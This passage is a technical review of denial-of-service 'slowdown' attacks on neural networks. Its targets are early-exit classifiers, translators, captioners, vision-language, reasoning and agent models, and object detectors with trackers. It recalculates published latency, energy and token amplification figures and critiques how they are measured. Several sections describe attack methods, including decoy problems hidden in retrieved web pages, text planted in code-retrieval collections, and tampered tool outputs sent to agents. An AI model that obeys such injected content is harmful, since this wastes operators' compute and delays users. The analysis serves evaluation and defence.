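Hong and colleagues also estimated the attack's effect on a system split between a small device and a server. The device runs MSDNet up to its first exit, and if the prediction there is not confident enough, it sends the image to the server, which runs the rest of the network. The round trip to a nearby Amazon server took about 11 milliseconds.

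Hong and colleagues report that, without an attack, the device sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 67% of Tiny ImageNet images to the server, with average latencies of 0.5 and 7.4 milliseconds. Under attack, it sent 96% and 99.97%, and latency rose to about 11 milliseconds on both datasets. Latency increased by a factor of about 22 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on Tiny ImageNet, although the attacks were about equally successful at keeping images from leaving the network at the first exit.

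These latencies match the share of images sent multiplied by 11 milliseconds, so they seem to include only the network delay. Computation time is not negligible, since an average MSDNet inference on Tiny ImageNet took about 10 milliseconds on standard hardware. Adding even a fixed 1 millisecond to both latencies would reduce the CIFAR-10 factor from 22 to 8. The test is good evidence of how many images the device transmits, but weaker evidence of the total time a user would wait.

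The body of the paper compares the victim's added latency with the time the attacker spends, about 2 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU. Latency rose by 3.6 milliseconds on Tiny ImageNet and 10.5 on CIFAR-10, which is 1.8 and 5.3 times the attacker's 2 milliseconds and roughly matches the latency amplification of "1.5–5×" in the abstract. That range is not a ratio to benign latency, which would be 1.5 on Tiny ImageNet (11 ÷ 7.4) and 22 on CIFAR-10. The two ranges are easy to confuse because both start at 1.5, but using "5×" as the latency factor for CIFAR-10 understates the result by a factor of more than four.

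### Layers, channels and estimated energy

Attacks on layer-skipping networks began with *ILFO* (2020), which uses a network's intermediate outputs as a proxy for energy consumption and searches for inputs that activate as many layers as possible. *GradAuto* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that ILFO recovered more than 84% of the computation that SkipNet, a layer-skipping classifier, saves on CIFAR-10, and more than 81% on ImageNet.

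GradAuto extends the attack to channels. Pan and colleagues weight each gate by its layer's share of the network's computation instead of counting all open gates equally, so forcing one large layer to run counts as much as forcing two layers half its size. They report that GradAuto recovers 100% of the saved FLOPs on average, for both skipped layers and skipped channels. If recovery can't exceed 100% for any image, almost no images can have resisted the attack.

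DeepSloth images also slow SkipNet somewhat, although it has no early exits. Hong and colleagues took images optimised on an MSDNet and fed them to a SkipNet that normally saved about half its computation. The saving fell to about 32%, so the attack recovered 36% of the saved computation. Because SkipNet had saved half, its operations also rose by 36%, and an attack that recovered 84% of the saving would have raised them by 84%.

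EREBA, published in 2022, targets energy use rather than the number of operations. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe it as a black-box attack, in which the attacker cannot see inside the network. It assumes that an adaptive network's energy use rises in steps as more of the network runs, and that the attacker can observe this through the system's diagnostics. The attacker uses these observations to build a model that estimates energy use, then searches for inputs with high estimates. Energy use is closer to the owner's costs than a count of layers is, but the attack depends on the accuracy of the estimator, which is built from one device's readings.

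### Adaptive solvers have no full model

A recovered share needs a full model for comparison, which a neural ODE with an adaptive solver does not have. The solver can keep reducing its steps until it meets some configured limit, and that limit says nothing about how much computation a typical input saves. Haque, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AntiNODE*, therefore measure slowdown relative to the same input without the attack. One measure is the share of inputs that become slower. The other is the mean relative slowdown, which for N inputs is

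mean relative slowdown = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (cost under attack − clean cost) ÷ clean cost

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues print this as a sum without dividing by N. Taken literally, their formula would make an attack look ten times as damaging on 1,000 inputs as on 100, so anyone using it should divide by N.

Both measures are necessary. The share of inputs slowed counts a 1% delay the same as a 300% delay. The mean delay is 50% whether every input takes 50% longer or one input in ten takes 500% longer and the rest take no longer, though in the second case most users would be unaffected.

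Haque and colleagues report an efficiency loss of up to 335%. Efficiency cannot fall by more than 100%, so the figure is most naturally read as an increase in resource use, to 4.35 times the baseline in the worst reported result.

### When FLOPs predict time

Most of these results are counts of operations. Navaneet and colleagues did not measure power but assumed that it rises with FLOPs. *DeSparsify* (2024) gives some support for this assumption, since one attack on ATS raised FLOPs by 74%, energy consumption by 72% and memory usage by 37%. In that case, FLOPs tracked energy closely but not memory. The possible increase in FLOPs also depends on how much computation the network was saving before the attack. ATS had saved only about a third of the operations in the SlowFormer tests, so restoring all of them would have added at most 55%. The network in *DeSparsify* must have saved at least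 43% for an attack to add 74%.

Time is harder to predict from FLOPs than energy is. FLOPs should predict it fairly well when the extra operations resemble those the network already performs, run one after another on the same device, and account for most of the response time. Skipped layers come closest to meeting these conditions, because each layer that runs must finish before the next can start. The prediction is less certain for dropped tokens, because a layer processes its tokens in parallel. If the reduced set of tokens does not fill the GPU, the full set may take nearly the same time, and an attack that restores the dropped tokens then adds many operations but little delay.

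Arithmetic seems to have been a small part of MSDNet's latency. An average inference on Tiny ImageNet needed 35 million FLOPs and took about 10 milliseconds, or 3.5 billion operations per second. A desktop processor can do many times that, so most of the 10 milliseconds probably went on moving data and starting each layer's routines. Latency would then depend more on how many layers run than on how many operations they contain.

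FLOPs predict time least accurately in the edge-cloud system. When an image just misses the first exit and leaves at the second, it needs few extra operations but a full round trip of 11 milliseconds. Delaying an image's exit from the second to the last adds many operations but no further transmission.

A direct test is to replace the FLOPs in SlowFormer's formula with the latencies of the efficient, full and attacked models, measured on the same device. If the efficient model is hardly faster than the full one, the denominator is close to zero and the attack can add back almost no time, whatever share of the operations it restores.

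## Output length in language, speech and vision-language models

Like a neural ODE with an adaptive solver, a model that generates its output one token at a time has no built-in maximum amount of computation against which to measure an attack. It stops only when it produces an end marker or reaches a configured output limit, so the limit determines how large the amplification factor can get. Attacks on translators, image captioners, speech recognisers and vision-language models, which generate text about an image, all exploit this. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues give these attacks the same objective, maximising the number of decoder calls. SlothSpeech (2023), for example, attacks speech recognisers this way.

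The factor by which an attack increases the number of output tokens can depend more on the length of a normal answer than on the attack, and time and energy often rise by quite different factors.

### What a token costs

The model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. It then generates output tokens one at a time, because each depends on the tokens before it. To avoid repeating work, it caches intermediate results for all earlier tokens and reads them back at every step. Gu and colleagues note that with such a cache, the attention work in each step grows roughly in proportion to context length.

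A simplified estimate for a prompt of m tokens and an output of n tokens is

time ≈ P + a × n + b × (m × n + n² ÷ 2)

where P is the time needed to process the prompt, a is the fixed time per decoder step, and b is the time needed to read one cached token. P makes the factor for time smaller than the factor for tokens. Suppose that P is 1 second, a is 0.03 seconds and b is negligible. Lengthening the output from 2 tokens to 400 multiplies the tokens by 200, but the time rises only from 1.06 to 13 seconds, a factor of about 12. The last term works in the opposite direction, since later tokens in a long output take longer than earlier ones.

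Batching also affects the energy used per token. For a model with seven billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, a server must read 14 gigabytes of weights at every decoder step. If it runs a step for eight requests together, it reads the weights once and produces eight tokens. Energy per token can therefore be much lower on a busy server than on a laboratory GPU that handles one request at a time. However, a long output also occupies memory that other users' requests could have used.

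### Relative increases and NMTSloth

Chen, Song and colleagues, in *NMTSloth*, tested three public translation models in 2022 and defined three measures, I-Loops, I-Latency and I-Energy. All have the same form:

relative increase = (value under attack − benign value) ÷ benign value × 100%

I-Loops applies this to decoder steps, I-Latency to response time and I-Energy to energy use.

NMTSloth starts from an ordinary sentence and uses the model's gradients to find the word that most affects when the end marker appears. It then tries inserting a character into that word, replacing a token, or making a replacement that preserves the sentence's grammatical structure. It keeps the change that produces the longest output. In one example, adding one letter to a German word raised translation time on a CPU from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds, a factor of 23.

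For each model, the researchers used 1,000 sentences and took readings on an Intel Xeon CPU and an NVIDIA 1080 Ti GPU. The table converts some of their results for a single change into amplification factors.

| Model and change | Output limit | Decoder steps | CPU time | CPU energy | GPU time | GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP, replaced token | 512 | 28.0 | 32.5 | 31.5 | 20.5 | 16.3 |
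| T5, replaced token | 200 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| AllenAI, same structure | 200 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| AllenAI, inserted character | 200 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

On the Helsinki model, processing the same attacked sentences took 31.5 times as much CPU energy as the originals but only 16.3 times as much GPU energy. GPU energy also rose by less than GPU time, so the card's average power fell by about 20%. Power probably fell because a GPU generating one token at a time spends much of each step waiting for data. In Shumailov and colleagues' main language experiments, energy had risen by more than time.

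The paper's headline ranges for the increase caused by a single change are 85–3,153% for CPU latency, 86–3,052% for CPU energy, 76–1,953% for GPU latency and 68–1,532% for GPU energy. The upper ends match the full results, but the lower ends leave out weaker results. Inserting a character into the AllenAI model's input raised CPU latency by only 27% and GPU latency by 22%. The full range for CPU latency is therefore 27–3,153%.

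*NMTSloth* also measures how often the attack works. It counts an input as a success if the extra decoder steps exceed a chosen multiple of the mean squared error in output length among ordinary inputs of the same size. With a multiple of five on the Helsinki model, 98% of sentences with inserted characters succeeded, against 76% of those with replaced tokens, even though replacing a token produced a far larger average increase. The threshold is questionable. The paper justifies a multiple of three by saying that 99.73% of ordinary inputs fall within it, but that rule applies to standard deviations, which are in tokens, while mean squared error is in squared tokens.

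### The output limit as a ceiling

Researchers examined 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,400 stated an output limit. For 1,370 of those (98%), the limit was 500 to 600 tokens. None of the models set a maximum running time, which the researchers attribute to its dependence on hardware.

The ceiling on the amplification factor for output tokens is

ceiling = output limit ÷ benign output length

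Suppose a normal translation is 20 tokens long and an attack stops the end marker from ever appearing. If the operator limits output to 500 tokens, the attack makes the output 500 ÷ 20 = 25 times as long, an increase of 2,400%. With a limit of 100 tokens, the same attack makes it 100 ÷ 20 = 5 times as long, an increase of 400%. The factor also falls when normal outputs are longer. If normal translations were 50 tokens long, it would be 10 under the 500-token limit.

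T5's outputs probably reached this ceiling, which was 200 tokens, since replacing two tokens and replacing three both raised its decoder steps by exactly 328.94%. The AllenAI model had the same limit, but its decoder steps rose by at most 129%, so a high limit does not guarantee a large increase. On the Helsinki model, the strongest attack multiplied decoder steps by 40. If that is a ratio of averages, normal outputs averaged at most about 13 tokens, because the limit was 512.

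The researchers argue that operators cannot solve the problem with a small limit because translations vary so much in length. In a collection of United Nations documents, a limit of 42 tokens would have cut short half of the Chinese-to-Russian translations. But the longest of these was 180 tokens, and the longest in the other four language pairs shown was 179. A limit of 200 would therefore have left all the translations intact while lowering the ceiling to 39% of its value at 512. Other kinds of text may need a higher limit.

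In *LLMEffiChecker*, Feng, Han and colleagues (2022) extended the work to 20,543 language models and found that most had output limits above 300 tokens. Among the ten most downloaded, limits ranged from 50 to 4,096 tokens, so an attack could stretch a normal 20-token answer to at most 2.5 times its length on one model and about 205 times on another. The paper's abstract gives average latency increases of 325–3,244%, but its list of contributions gives 291–12,536%. The wider range may include inputs with more than one change.

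### Captions that reach the limit

Chen, Song and colleagues, who also developed NMTSloth, attacked image-captioning models in *NICGSlowDown* (2022). They slightly altered images to delay the captioner's end marker, and measured I-Loop and I-Latency but not energy. They tested four captioners and limited captions to 60 tokens because the longest caption in the training data had 53.

The abstract says that the attack increases latency by up to 483.86%, but in the full results that figure is the increase in decoder steps. In the same test, latency rose by 198.76% on a CPU and 290.40% on a GPU. The number of steps was thus 5.8 times the original, while the running time was 3.0 times the original on the CPU and 3.9 times on the GPU. The abstract therefore overstates the CPU time under attack by a factor of nearly two.

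The 483.86% increase also appears to reflect the output limit. It did not change when the team varied an attack setting over a hundredfold range, probably because the captions had already reached the 60-token limit. If so, normal captions would have averaged about ten tokens, since the attack made them 5.8 times as long.

Latency rises by less than decoder steps because the captioner must first analyse the picture, which takes the same time however long the caption is. If the decoder accounts for a share d of the normal response time and every step takes equally long, then

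increase in latency = d × increase in decoder steps

For the captioner with the largest increase, this gives a share of 41% on the CPU and 60% on the GPU. The formula does not fit every result. On another captioner, one version of the attack increased steps by 481% and CPU latency by 87%, which would require d to be 18%. A second version increased steps by 271% and CPU latency by 8%, which would require d to be 3%.

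Timing errors may be part of the explanation. Adding random noise to the pictures increased one captioner's decoder steps by only 0.24% but its measured GPU latency by 31%. Latency differences of that size are therefore weak evidence of an attack in this experiment, but the increases of 200% or more are much larger than this variation.

A user would probably notice the attack because, although the attacked picture looks normal, its caption is long and mostly wrong. BLEU, a score for how closely a caption matches human ones, fell by 69–100%.

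### Length, time and energy in vision-language models

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, applied the same idea to four larger models that describe pictures. Across the four models, attacked images increased average output length by factors of 7.87 on one set of photographs and 8.56 on another. Within each model, time and energy rose roughly linearly with output length. This supports using length to rank attacks on one model, but if the line does not start at zero, the amplification factors for length, time and energy will differ.

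The time and energy used per output token vary widely between models. Outputs of about 320 tokens took 5.13 seconds and 407 joules on one of the four models, and 67.14 seconds and 2,113 joules on another. Per token, the slower model took about 13 times as long and used about five times as much energy.

Verbose Images and NICGSlowDown were much weaker in later tests on video. *VidDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adapted them to three models that answer questions about video, and found that neither added more than a few tokens in most tests. The adaptations were made by a team proposing a rival attack, and may not have been as well tuned as the originals. The team's own attack places one fixed patch in the corner of every frame and works on videos the attacker has not seen.

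The headline result is that tokens increased by a factor of more than 205 and latency by a factor of more than 15. These figures come from different models, and the second seems to be a mistake. In the run where tokens increased by a factor of 205, latency rose from 0.38 to 11.47 seconds, a factor of 30. The "15×" refers to a model whose latency rose from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds, a factor of 97. That is an increase of 15.41 seconds, which appears to have been reported as a multiple. Two other reported multiples, "9.9×" and "11.6×", also match increases in seconds.

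The next table gives the factors recalculated from the published averages. BDDX and D²-City contain driving videos, and VideoSimpleQA contains general ones.

| Model and dataset | Tokens, benign → attacked | Token ratio as published | Token ratio from averages | Seconds, benign → attacked | Latency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, BDDX | 2.00 → 411.45 | 205.7 | 205.7 | 0.38 → 11.47 | 30 |
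| Qwen3-VL, BDDX | 2.00 → 394.60 | 197.3 | 197.3 | 0.16 → 15.57 | 97 |
| Qwen3-VL, D²-City | 2.00 → 254.80 | 127.4 | 127.4 | 0.73 → 10.66 | 15 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, BDDX | 28.40 → 333.50 | 67.1 | 11.7 | 1.12 → 9.38 | 8.4 |
| Video-LLaVA, VideoSimpleQA | 30.65 → 462.55 | 17.9 | 15.1 | 1.05 → 12.67 | 12 |

Under attack, Video-LLaVA produced more tokens on VideoSimpleQA than on BDDX, but its token factor on VideoSimpleQA was about 14 times smaller. Its normal answers on BDDX were only two tokens long, so each extra token raised the factor more. The factor of 205 on BDDX mainly means that the attack turned a one-word answer into a page of text. Output was limited to 512 tokens, so the highest possible factor for a two-token answer was 256, and another test reached 255.7.

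Where normal answers vary in length, the published token ratios are higher than the average output lengths imply, probably because Tang and colleagues calculated a ratio for each video and then averaged the ratios. This gives great weight to videos with very short normal answers. On LLaVA-NeXT, even random noise had a token ratio of 5.15, although it raised the average output only from 28.40 to 31.35 tokens. Total tokens under attack divided by total tokens in normal answers is a better guide to the operator's extra work.

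Results vary between experiments even with the same model and dataset. Qwen3-VL produced an average of 394.6 tokens on BDDX in the main comparison, 172.6 in the default setting of a test of the attack's components, and 487.25 in a test of sampling settings. These outputs are about 197, 86 and 244 times as long as a normal answer of two tokens.

*DRAINCODE* (2026) attacks code generators that add retrieved code to their prompts, by planting text in the collection they retrieve from. In one example, the generator wrote two correct lines and then continued with unnecessary code until it reached the output limit. The paper reports outputs 3 to 10 times as long, with increases of 85% in latency and 49% in energy. If these figures came from the same runs, prompt processing would have to account for about 58% of the normal response time if output tripled, and about 91% if it grew tenfold. The second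 share is implausibly high for most code generation, so the three figures should not be combined to calculate time or energy per token. The energy readings cover only the GPU, and *DRAINCODE* warns that they may understate total consumption.

Other attacks craft the text of the prompt. Tang and colleagues put Engorgio, a 2024 attack on language models, and Crabs in this group, and give a latency factor of more than 250 for Crabs. That figure cannot be ranked against the 205 for video without the output limit and the normal answer length, and the 205 measures tokens, not latency.

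### Reasoning tokens

A reasoning model writes intermediate text before its answer. This text takes decoder steps just as visible text does, but many services hide it, so an attack can multiply the work while the answer stays short.

*ReasoningBomb* (2026) uses short prompts that cause very long reasoning. Its amplification ratio of 286.7 is the output length divided by the prompt length. This ratio is useful to an attacker who pays for or transmits the prompt, but it does not measure the increase over normal use. A harmless 20-token question that leads to 1,222 reasoning tokens has a ratio of 61.

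The attack produced 6.5 to 7 times as much reasoning as benign questions did. Its strongest version averaged 19,263 reasoning tokens, which is 15.8 times the 1,222 for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 4.5 times the 4,276 for SimpleBench, which tests everyday reasoning. The published factor of 7.0 matches a comparison with the average of those two token counts. Problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, needed 12,338 tokens, so the attack produced only 1.56 times as many. An operator whose users mostly ask hard mathematical questions would therefore find the attack much less unusual than an operator of a trivia service would.

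In *OverThink* (2025), the attacker hides a decoy problem in material that the model reads, such as a retrieved web page. The model works on the decoy as well as the user's question, and the attacker tries to preserve the expected answer. The attack multiplied the number of reasoning tokens by up to 27 on the question sets FreshQA, 46 on SQuAD and 12 on MuSR. In initial tests, the increase was up to 2.7 times on inputs that included images and up to 12.7 times on coding agents.

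These are maximum increases in reasoning tokens, so the factor for all output is lower. Suppose a normal response has 500 reasoning tokens and a 200-token answer. Multiplying the reasoning by 27 raises the total from 700 to 13,700 tokens, a factor of about 20. The decoy also lengthens the prompt, which adds work that a count of reasoning tokens does not include.

### Agents and repeated calls

An agent may call a model many times to complete one task, using the results of each tool call to decide what to do next. A limit on the length of each reply therefore does not cap the total output for the task. With a limit of 4,000 tokens per reply, an agent that calls the model 20 times can generate up to 80,000 tokens.

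*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) considers an attacker who controls a tool and changes the text it sends to the agent. The paper counts output tokens over the whole sequence of model replies and tool calls, and separately records whether the agent completed the user's task. This distinguishes an attack that quietly adds tokens to a task the agent still completes from one that leaves the agent stuck in a task it fails.

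Counting output tokens still leaves out the work of processing the prompt. In a typical agent, earlier replies and tool results become part of the prompt for the next call. If each of 20 calls adds 1,000 tokens to the context, the model generates or receives 20,000 new tokens but processes prompts totalling about 200,000. A server that keeps the cache between calls can avoid much of the repeated processing, so the same token count can mean quite different amounts of computation.

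The factor also depends on the choice of tasks. *Beyond Max Tokens* defines a set of queries for which the agent uses the attacker's tool even before the attack. If all of an operator's queries normally cost the same, a tenth of them use that tool, and the attack makes each of those 50 times as expensive, total cost rises by a factor of 5.9.

### Why tokens are not a common unit

Tokenizers divide text differently, so the same text from an attack can have different token counts on different models, and a limit of 200 tokens allows different amounts of text. The three translators in *NMTSloth* had vocabularies of 32,100, 42,024 and 65,001 entries. A larger vocabulary can usually express a sentence in fewer tokens, but the model must then score more candidates at every step.

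The model matters even more, but its size alone does not predict the time per token. A large model normally needs more arithmetic per token than a small one, although some models use only part of their parameters for each token. In the video tests on BDDX, each additional token took about 39 milliseconds on Qwen3-VL, which has four billion parameters, and about 27 milliseconds on Video-LLaVA, which has seven billion. Adding 400 tokens would delay the smaller model by about 16 seconds and the larger one by about 11.

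Dividing the added time or energy by the number of added tokens gives a conversion rate for one model on one machine. It applies only to similar prompt lengths, batch sizes and decoding settings. Beam search, for example, develops several candidate outputs at once, so a step with five candidates takes more computation than a step with one, but both count as one step in I-Loops.

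## Candidate boxes, tracks and deadlines in machine perception

An object detector lists a box for every object it finds, so the length of its output depends on its input, as it does for a text generator. In a car or robot, later stages must process this list before the machine can act, usually within a fixed time. Measuring an attack on such a system means counting the boxes or tracks each stage handles and checking whether the final result meets its deadline.

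### What each stage processes

A camera frame first passes through the detector's neural network, which makes a fixed number of predictions. For a 640 × 640 pixel image, the widely used detector YOLOv5 makes 25,200 and the later YOLOv8 makes 8,400. Each prediction has a box, a class and a confidence score. The network does the same arithmetic for an empty street as for a crowded one, so adding objects does not slow it down.

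NMS first discards predictions with low confidence, then compares the remaining ones, called candidates, in pairs. A hundred candidates form 4,950 pairs, while 20,000 form about 200 million.

Many systems pass the surviving boxes, or detections, to a tracker, which links detections of the same object across successive frames. It predicts the current position of each existing track and pairs these predictions with the new detections. As Gu and colleagues explain, M tracks and N detections require a table of M × N scores, and finding the best pairing can take time that grows with the cube of the larger number. Unmatched detections can start new tracks, and the tracker keeps each track for some time after its object is last detected. False detections can therefore add work to many later frames.

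### Boxes entering and leaving NMS

The time NMS takes depends mainly on the number of boxes that enter it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, modelled it as

NMS time ≈ s × (C² + B × C)

where C is the number of candidates entering, B is the number of boxes leaving, and s depends on the hardware. B cannot exceed C, so keeping every box takes at most twice as long as removing almost all of them. When there are few candidates, fixed overheads dominate and the time hardly changes.

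They tested the model on attacked images using a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and other devices, and varied how much overlap NMS tolerates. At the strictest setting, the image with the median processing time took 200 milliseconds and had 20,579 candidates, of which 550 survived. When NMS removed nothing, the median image took 245 milliseconds and had 24,381 candidates. NMS output 44 times as many boxes, but processing took only 23% longer, and the 18% rise in candidates could explain all of that increase.

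Limiting one of these counts does not limit the other. In the Ultralytics software that runs many YOLO models, the max_nms setting allows at most 30,000 candidates into NMS, and max_det allows at most 300 detections out by default. Gu and colleagues call these an admission cap and an emission cap. The admission cap never takes effect on YOLOv5 at the usual image size, because the network cannot produce 30,000 predictions. The emission cap takes effect only after NMS finishes, so it limits the number of detections the tracker receives from each frame but does not make NMS faster.

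Even with a cap on detections per frame, a tracker can accumulate tracks over several frames. If 300 false detections arrive in every frame and the tracker keeps unmatched tracks for 30 frames, it could hold about 9,000 tracks. According to Gu and colleagues, SlowTrack, an attack on trackers, remained effective with a cap of 500 detections per frame.

### From candidates to milliseconds

The Overload attack alters each image to make the detector confident in as many predictions as possible. It raised the median time for detection and NMS from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds, a factor of 13, for the small model YOLOv5s on the Jetson NX. In the median attacked image, NMS received 24,000 candidates and kept 2,250 boxes. The tenfold increase in the paper's abstract matches a separate test, in which the average time per image in a continuous stream rose from 23 to 230 milliseconds.

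Even on one model and one device, the number of candidates only roughly predicts the total time. One attacked image had 23,112 candidates and took 122 milliseconds, while another had 24,778 and took 278 milliseconds. If NMS time grows with the square of the number of candidates, the 7% increase should add about 15% to the NMS time, but the total time was 2.3 times as long. Chen and colleagues note that the arrangement of the boxes also affects the time.

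The same stream test gave factors of 3.4 on an A100 (38 milliseconds added), 3.7 on an A10 (38 milliseconds) and 5.6 on a 1080 Ti (51 milliseconds). On the Jetson, the attack added 207 milliseconds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, profiled NMS on several devices to explain such differences. On small Jetson computers, most of the added time went on calculating overlaps, and the time this takes grows with the square of the number of candidates. On desktop GPUs, most of the time went on moving data between the GPU and the CPU, which grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

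Their model makes it possible to convert a deadline into a limit on candidates. If NMS takes a × C² + b × C, and R is the time left after the detector has run, the largest number of candidates that meets the deadline is

C = (√(b² + 4 × a × R) − b) ÷ (2 × a)

The paper's printed formula subtracts the term containing R instead of adding it, so more available time would allow fewer candidates.

The Overload measurements also give a rough limit for the Jetson NX. With YOLOv5n, an even smaller model, an image with 11,925 candidates took 22.6 milliseconds and one with 16,405 took 39.8. At 30 frames per second, the system has 33 milliseconds per frame, so the limit would fall somewhere between these counts. YOLOv8 can produce only 8,400 candidates at the same image size, so an attack might not reach the limit on this device if the network itself ran about as fast as YOLOv5n.

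In *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi (2026) measured candidates, NMS time and total time together. Their attack, Groundswell, adds the same pattern to every image. The pattern can leave a central band of the image unaltered, because most real objects in driving images appear there. The table shows their results on an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU.

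| Detector and attack setting | Candidates | NMS time (ms) | Total time (ms) | Original detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, strongest | 101 → 19,000 | 1.7 → 30.7 | 15.2 → 41.4 | 18% |
| YOLOv5s, least conspicuous | 101 → 13,000 | 1.7 → 11.6 | 15.2 → 24.0 | 64% |
| YOLOv8s, strongest | 52 → 6,400 | 1.5 → 5.2 | 12.8 → 18.2 | 21% |
| YOLOv11s, strongest | 50 → 7,500 | 1.6 → 6.4 | 15.3 → 20.9 | 9% |

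On YOLOv5s, the strongest attack multiplied the number of candidate boxes by 188, NMS time by 18 and total time by 2.7. The paper's text gives a more than 300-fold increase in candidates and an increase of about 250% in execution time, but the measured values correspond to 188-fold and 172%. On the two newer detectors, the attack multiplied candidates by more than 120 but increased total time by only about 40%.

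### EVADE's re-tests

Most of these results come from papers that introduced a new attack. In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) instead tested existing attacks under a wider range of conditions. Their framework, EVADE, covered the four NMS attacks with public code: Daedalus, Overload, *Phantom Sponges* (2023) and its successor, Beyond PhantomSponges. They used 15 YOLO models, seven hardware platforms, three file formats for deployed models, three datasets and three defences, and generated 114 sets of attacked images.

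According to Gu and colleagues' summary of the results, the attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions, or between model sizes within a version, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model the victim used. The fixed patterns from Phantom Sponges and its successor also failed on images from a different dataset, even when both datasets contained driving scenes. Attacks still worked after conversion to another file format, and Overload also worked on models that stored their numbers at lower precision. Monteuuis and colleagues concluded that, in their current form, NMS latency attacks are "just fantasy".

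The evidence on transfer is more direct than the evidence on time. The hardware tests timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes and compared the results with application budgets of 100 to 500 milliseconds. By these measurements, an attack could not produce enough candidates to exceed the budgets if NMS ran on a GPU. On a CPU, NMS time could reach 2 seconds with YOLOv5 but stayed under 500 milliseconds with YOLOv8, because YOLOv8 passes fewer candidates to NMS.

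This conclusion depends on the budget. Xia and colleagues set theirs at 30 milliseconds, so the strongest Groundswell result, 41.4 milliseconds, exceeds their budget but not EVADE's. Overload's results are harder to reconcile with EVADE's, since about 90% of attacked YOLOv5s images took more than 120 milliseconds on the Jetson NX. The device or the NMS software may explain the difference. Gu and colleagues complain that the original evaluations left out settings that strongly affect the result, including the confidence threshold and the NMS implementation.

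They also criticise EVADE for judging defences by the number of detections after NMS. When Monteuuis and colleagues lowered max_det from 300 to 10, this number fell from 152–300 under attack to 6–8, close to the five on ordinary images. But the cap would have kept it at or below 10 however many candidates NMS had processed. The test therefore shows that the cap protects the tracker from large numbers of detections in each frame, but not that NMS ran faster.

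EVADE also left out DetStorm, an attack by Muller, Song and colleagues that projects light into the scene, because its code was not public. Monteuuis and Petit, who co-wrote both papers, argue that DetStorm shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges, but they did not test this. Gu and colleagues cite delays of up to 8.1 seconds for DetStorm, so leaving it out makes EVADE's general conclusion less secure than its findings about the four attacks it tested.

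### How much one stage slows the whole system

Suppose a system normally takes time T, and the attacked stage accounts for a share f of it. An attack that multiplies that stage's time by A leaves the rest, (1 − f) × T, unchanged and raises the stage's own time to A × f × T. Adding these and dividing by T gives

end-to-end factor = 1 + f × (A − 1)

This assumes that the stages run one after another. If the deadline is D, the system misses it when

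A > 1 + (D − T) ÷ (f × T)

The fraction is the spare time before the deadline divided by the stage's normal time.

In the Groundswell experiments on YOLOv5s, NMS normally takes 1.7 of 15.2 milliseconds, or 11%. The strongest attack multiplies NMS time by 18.1, so the formula gives an end-to-end slowdown factor of 2.9, compared with the measured 2.7. For YOLOv8s, it gives 1.29, compared with the measured 1.42. The first estimate is too high and the second too low because the time outside NMS also changed between runs. With a 30-millisecond deadline, YOLOv5s misses only if NMS takes at least 9.7 times as long as normal. The strongest setting exceeds this threshold, but the least conspicuous one multiplies NMS time by only 6.8, and detection finishes 6 milliseconds before the deadline.

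The formula can also convert a reported slowdown in one stage into an increase in total time. Gu and colleagues cite an increase in NMS time of up to 550% for Beyond PhantomSponges on a small YOLOv5 model. If NMS normally took 11% of the total time, as in the Groundswell tests, a 550% increase would raise the total by about 60%.

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how far apart the two factors can be. Gu and colleagues report that it slowed the tracking stage by an average factor of 453.8 and the whole camera pipeline by 28.4. Rearranging the formula gives the tracker's normal share:

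f = (28.4 − 1) ÷ (453.8 − 1) ≈ 0.06

The tracker thus took about 6% of the normal processing time. This is an estimate because averages of ratios may not fit the formula exactly, and the share was smaller if the attack also slowed NMS. At 6%, the tracker can take 17 times as long before the total time doubles.

The factor by which tracking slows also varies with the system. Gu and colleagues cite a measurement of SlowTrack against the common tracker ByteTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, which is more powerful than the Jetson NX. The number of tracks rose from 20.5 to 1,677.7, and tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.9 milliseconds, a factor of 43. That is less than a tenth of 453.8, but tracking alone still took longer than four frame intervals at 30 frames per second.

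### Measuring missed deadlines

The simplest measure is the deadline-miss rate, the share of frames whose results arrive late. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the rate under attack minus the normal rate. The ratio of the two rates is undefined if the system normally misses no deadlines, and a well-designed system seldom misses any.

A miss rate does not distinguish a delay of 1 millisecond from one of several seconds. Two further measures do:

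slack = deadline − completion time

tardiness = completion time − deadline if the result is late, and 0 otherwise

With a deadline of 30 ms, a result that takes 24.0 ms has a slack of 6.0 ms and no tardiness. One that takes 41.4 ms has a slack of −11.4 ms and a tardiness of 11.4 ms.

The order of the misses matters too. A system that misses every tenth deadline and one that misses ten in a row out of a hundred both have a miss rate of 10%. But at 30 frames per second, ten misses in a row leave the system without a timely result for a third of a second, in which a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers almost 5 metres. Gu and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the longest run of missed deadlines and the time the system needs to recover after an attack.

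Delays can also accumulate. If a frame arrives every 33.3 milliseconds and takes 41.4 milliseconds to process, the delay grows by about 8 milliseconds with each frame and reaches almost a quarter of a second after 30 frames. A system that drops old frames avoids this backlog but processes about 24 frames per second instead of 30.

### When the detector no longer needs NMS

Some newer detectors learn to produce one box per object, so they don't need NMS. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether latency attacks are still possible without it. They attacked two such YOLO models, YOLOv10 and YOLO26, and RT-DETR, which has a different design. The detectors ran on the GPU of a Jetson AGX Orin and the trackers on its CPU.

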